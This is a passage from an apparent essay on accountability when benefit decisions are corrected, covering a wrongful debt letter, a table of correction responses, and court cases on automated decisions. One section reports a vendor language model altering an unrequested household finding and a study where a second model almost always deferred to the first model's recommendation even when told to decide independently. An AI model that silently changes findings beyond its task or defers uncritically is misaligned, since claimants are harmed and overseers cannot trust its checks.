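> We told you that you owed 2,860. This was our mistake. We divided your yearly income of 26,000 by 26 and assumed you earned 1,000 every fortnight. Your payslips show that you earned nothing in the 13 fortnights you claimed for. We paid you the right amount, and you owe nothing.

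The letter states the error, so she can warn a friend who has a similar debt. Agencies may be reluctant to admit fault so plainly, particularly if they expect compensation claims. This is one reason to require the sentence about the mistake instead of letting each official decide whether to include it.

A full record would be excessive for correcting a misspelt street name. When a correction changes somebody's entitlement, software can fill in most of the record, and an official has to write only the cause of the error, the new reasons and why anything was kept.

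### Who answers for the result

The five responses differ in who is left responsible and which rights remain intact. The details vary between legal systems, so the table describes what usually follows if the agency keeps good records.

| Response | Who answers for the result | What an outsider can check | Which reasons stand | Which right of appeal remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted feedback | The original decision-maker, and the reviewer for anything the feedback dictated | The feedback, and the decision before and after it | The new ones, if the decision-maker rewrote all the affected text | The ordinary appeal, if the agency issues a new decision |
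| Partial re-decision | Whoever redid the steps, and the first decision-maker for the rest | Each reopened step, and the reason for preserving the others | Old reasons for preserved findings, new ones for the rest | An appeal against the new outcome, though preserved findings may be hard to reopen |
| Remittal | The new decision-maker | The directions and a complete second decision | The new ones, plus any preserved findings | Usually the ordinary appeal again |
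| Substitution | The reviewer | The reviewer's own reasons | The reviewer's, plus any findings the reviewer adopted | Often a narrower one, as AEB discovered |
| System repair | Whoever owns the system | The change log and test results | The old ones, in every past case that nobody reopens | None against the repair itself; people can still challenge their own decisions within the time limit |

Remittal and substitution usually identify one person or body as responsible for the result. Partial re-decision divides responsibility among several, which makes the record more important. A system repair leaves past claimants worst off, because the wrong reasons they were given still stand and their time to appeal may run out before anyone announces the fault.

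### When several people and systems contributed

Suppose a reviewer discovers the averaging. A language model from an outside vendor then rewrites the decision with an income of 0, and an official signs it. The model also changes the household finding by mistake, so the claimant's next payments are too low. The reviewer checked only the income. The official assumed the reviewer had checked everything, and the vendor points to a contract that leaves all decisions to the agency.

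Having a second model make the final decision may add little protection against errors. In a peer-review test by Xie and colleagues, one model recommended whether to accept a scientific paper and a second made the final decision. The second followed the first in 933 of 944 decisions. When the researchers told it to decide independently and to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Some agreement is natural because both models had the same paper and reviews. But the researchers had set up these cases so that most reviewers argued, in vague terms, against the paper's real outcome, and when the first model sided with those reviewers, the second seldom corrected it.

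Officials can fall into the same role. Galetta and Hofmann compare it to a *trompe-l'œil*, a painting that creates an illusion of depth, because the official who gives final approval may have no practical way to check what the system did. They argue that an authority's duty to give reasons stays the same whether it wrote the software or bought it. They want the authority to state in its reasons that it used an automated tool, and to identify the tool, databases and data.

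Some cases hold the final decision-maker to this duty. Daly describes *Barre*, a 2022 Canadian case in which two women lost their refugee status because a minister produced photographs that supposedly matched them to Kenyan students. They argued that the match probably came from facial recognition software, which often misidentifies women of colour. The decision-maker refused to look into this, and the court set the decision aside, mainly because the decision-maker gave inadequate reasons for refusing. A decision-maker who relies on another body's output therefore has to address a serious objection to how that body produced it.

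*Regents* adds that someone else's binding conclusion settles only the question it covers. Duke had to accept the Attorney General's view of the law, but that view concerned the programme's benefits, such as permission to work, and she could still have protected people from deportation. She ended both and gave no reason for ending the protection. The Supreme Court held that she should have considered keeping it, while Justice Thomas objected to examining the decision piece by piece. By the majority's reasoning, an official who receives a reviewer's finding of 0 income still has to justify the household finding.

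A correction may not bind the agency if nobody decided to make it. In *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case that Daly discusses, most of the judges held that a computer-generated letter was not a "decision", because it did not result from a mental process of reaching a conclusion. If a court took the same view of an automatic letter cancelling the claimant's debt, she might not be able to hold the agency to it. Having a named official actually decide to cancel the debt would protect her.

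Narrow corrections can also make responsibility clearer. Before the correction, it was hard to tell who was at fault for the income demand. The corrected record shows that the tax office supplied an accurate total, the developer divided it by 26, the reviewer replaced the result with 0, and the official imposed a penalty without the necessary finding. If the agency had sent the whole case to a new official, the claimant might have received the right result without anybody learning who had made a mistake.

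This argument is persuasive when the record names someone responsible for each part and one person is also responsible for the whole decision. Without that person, everyone can defend their own part even when the decision is wrong, as in the case with the altered household finding. The official who signs therefore needs to see every change since the last decision, including those nobody asked for, and to have the time and authority to refuse to sign.

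The record should also show how the case reached that official. In Daly's example of Canadian visa applications, software approves the eligibility of simple cases and sends complicated ones to officers. The officers may come to expect problems in any file they receive, but a court that reviews a refusal sees only the information in that file. In the income case, one more line could state how the software had flagged the case and how long the official spent on it. This could help a court judge whether the official really considered the correction.
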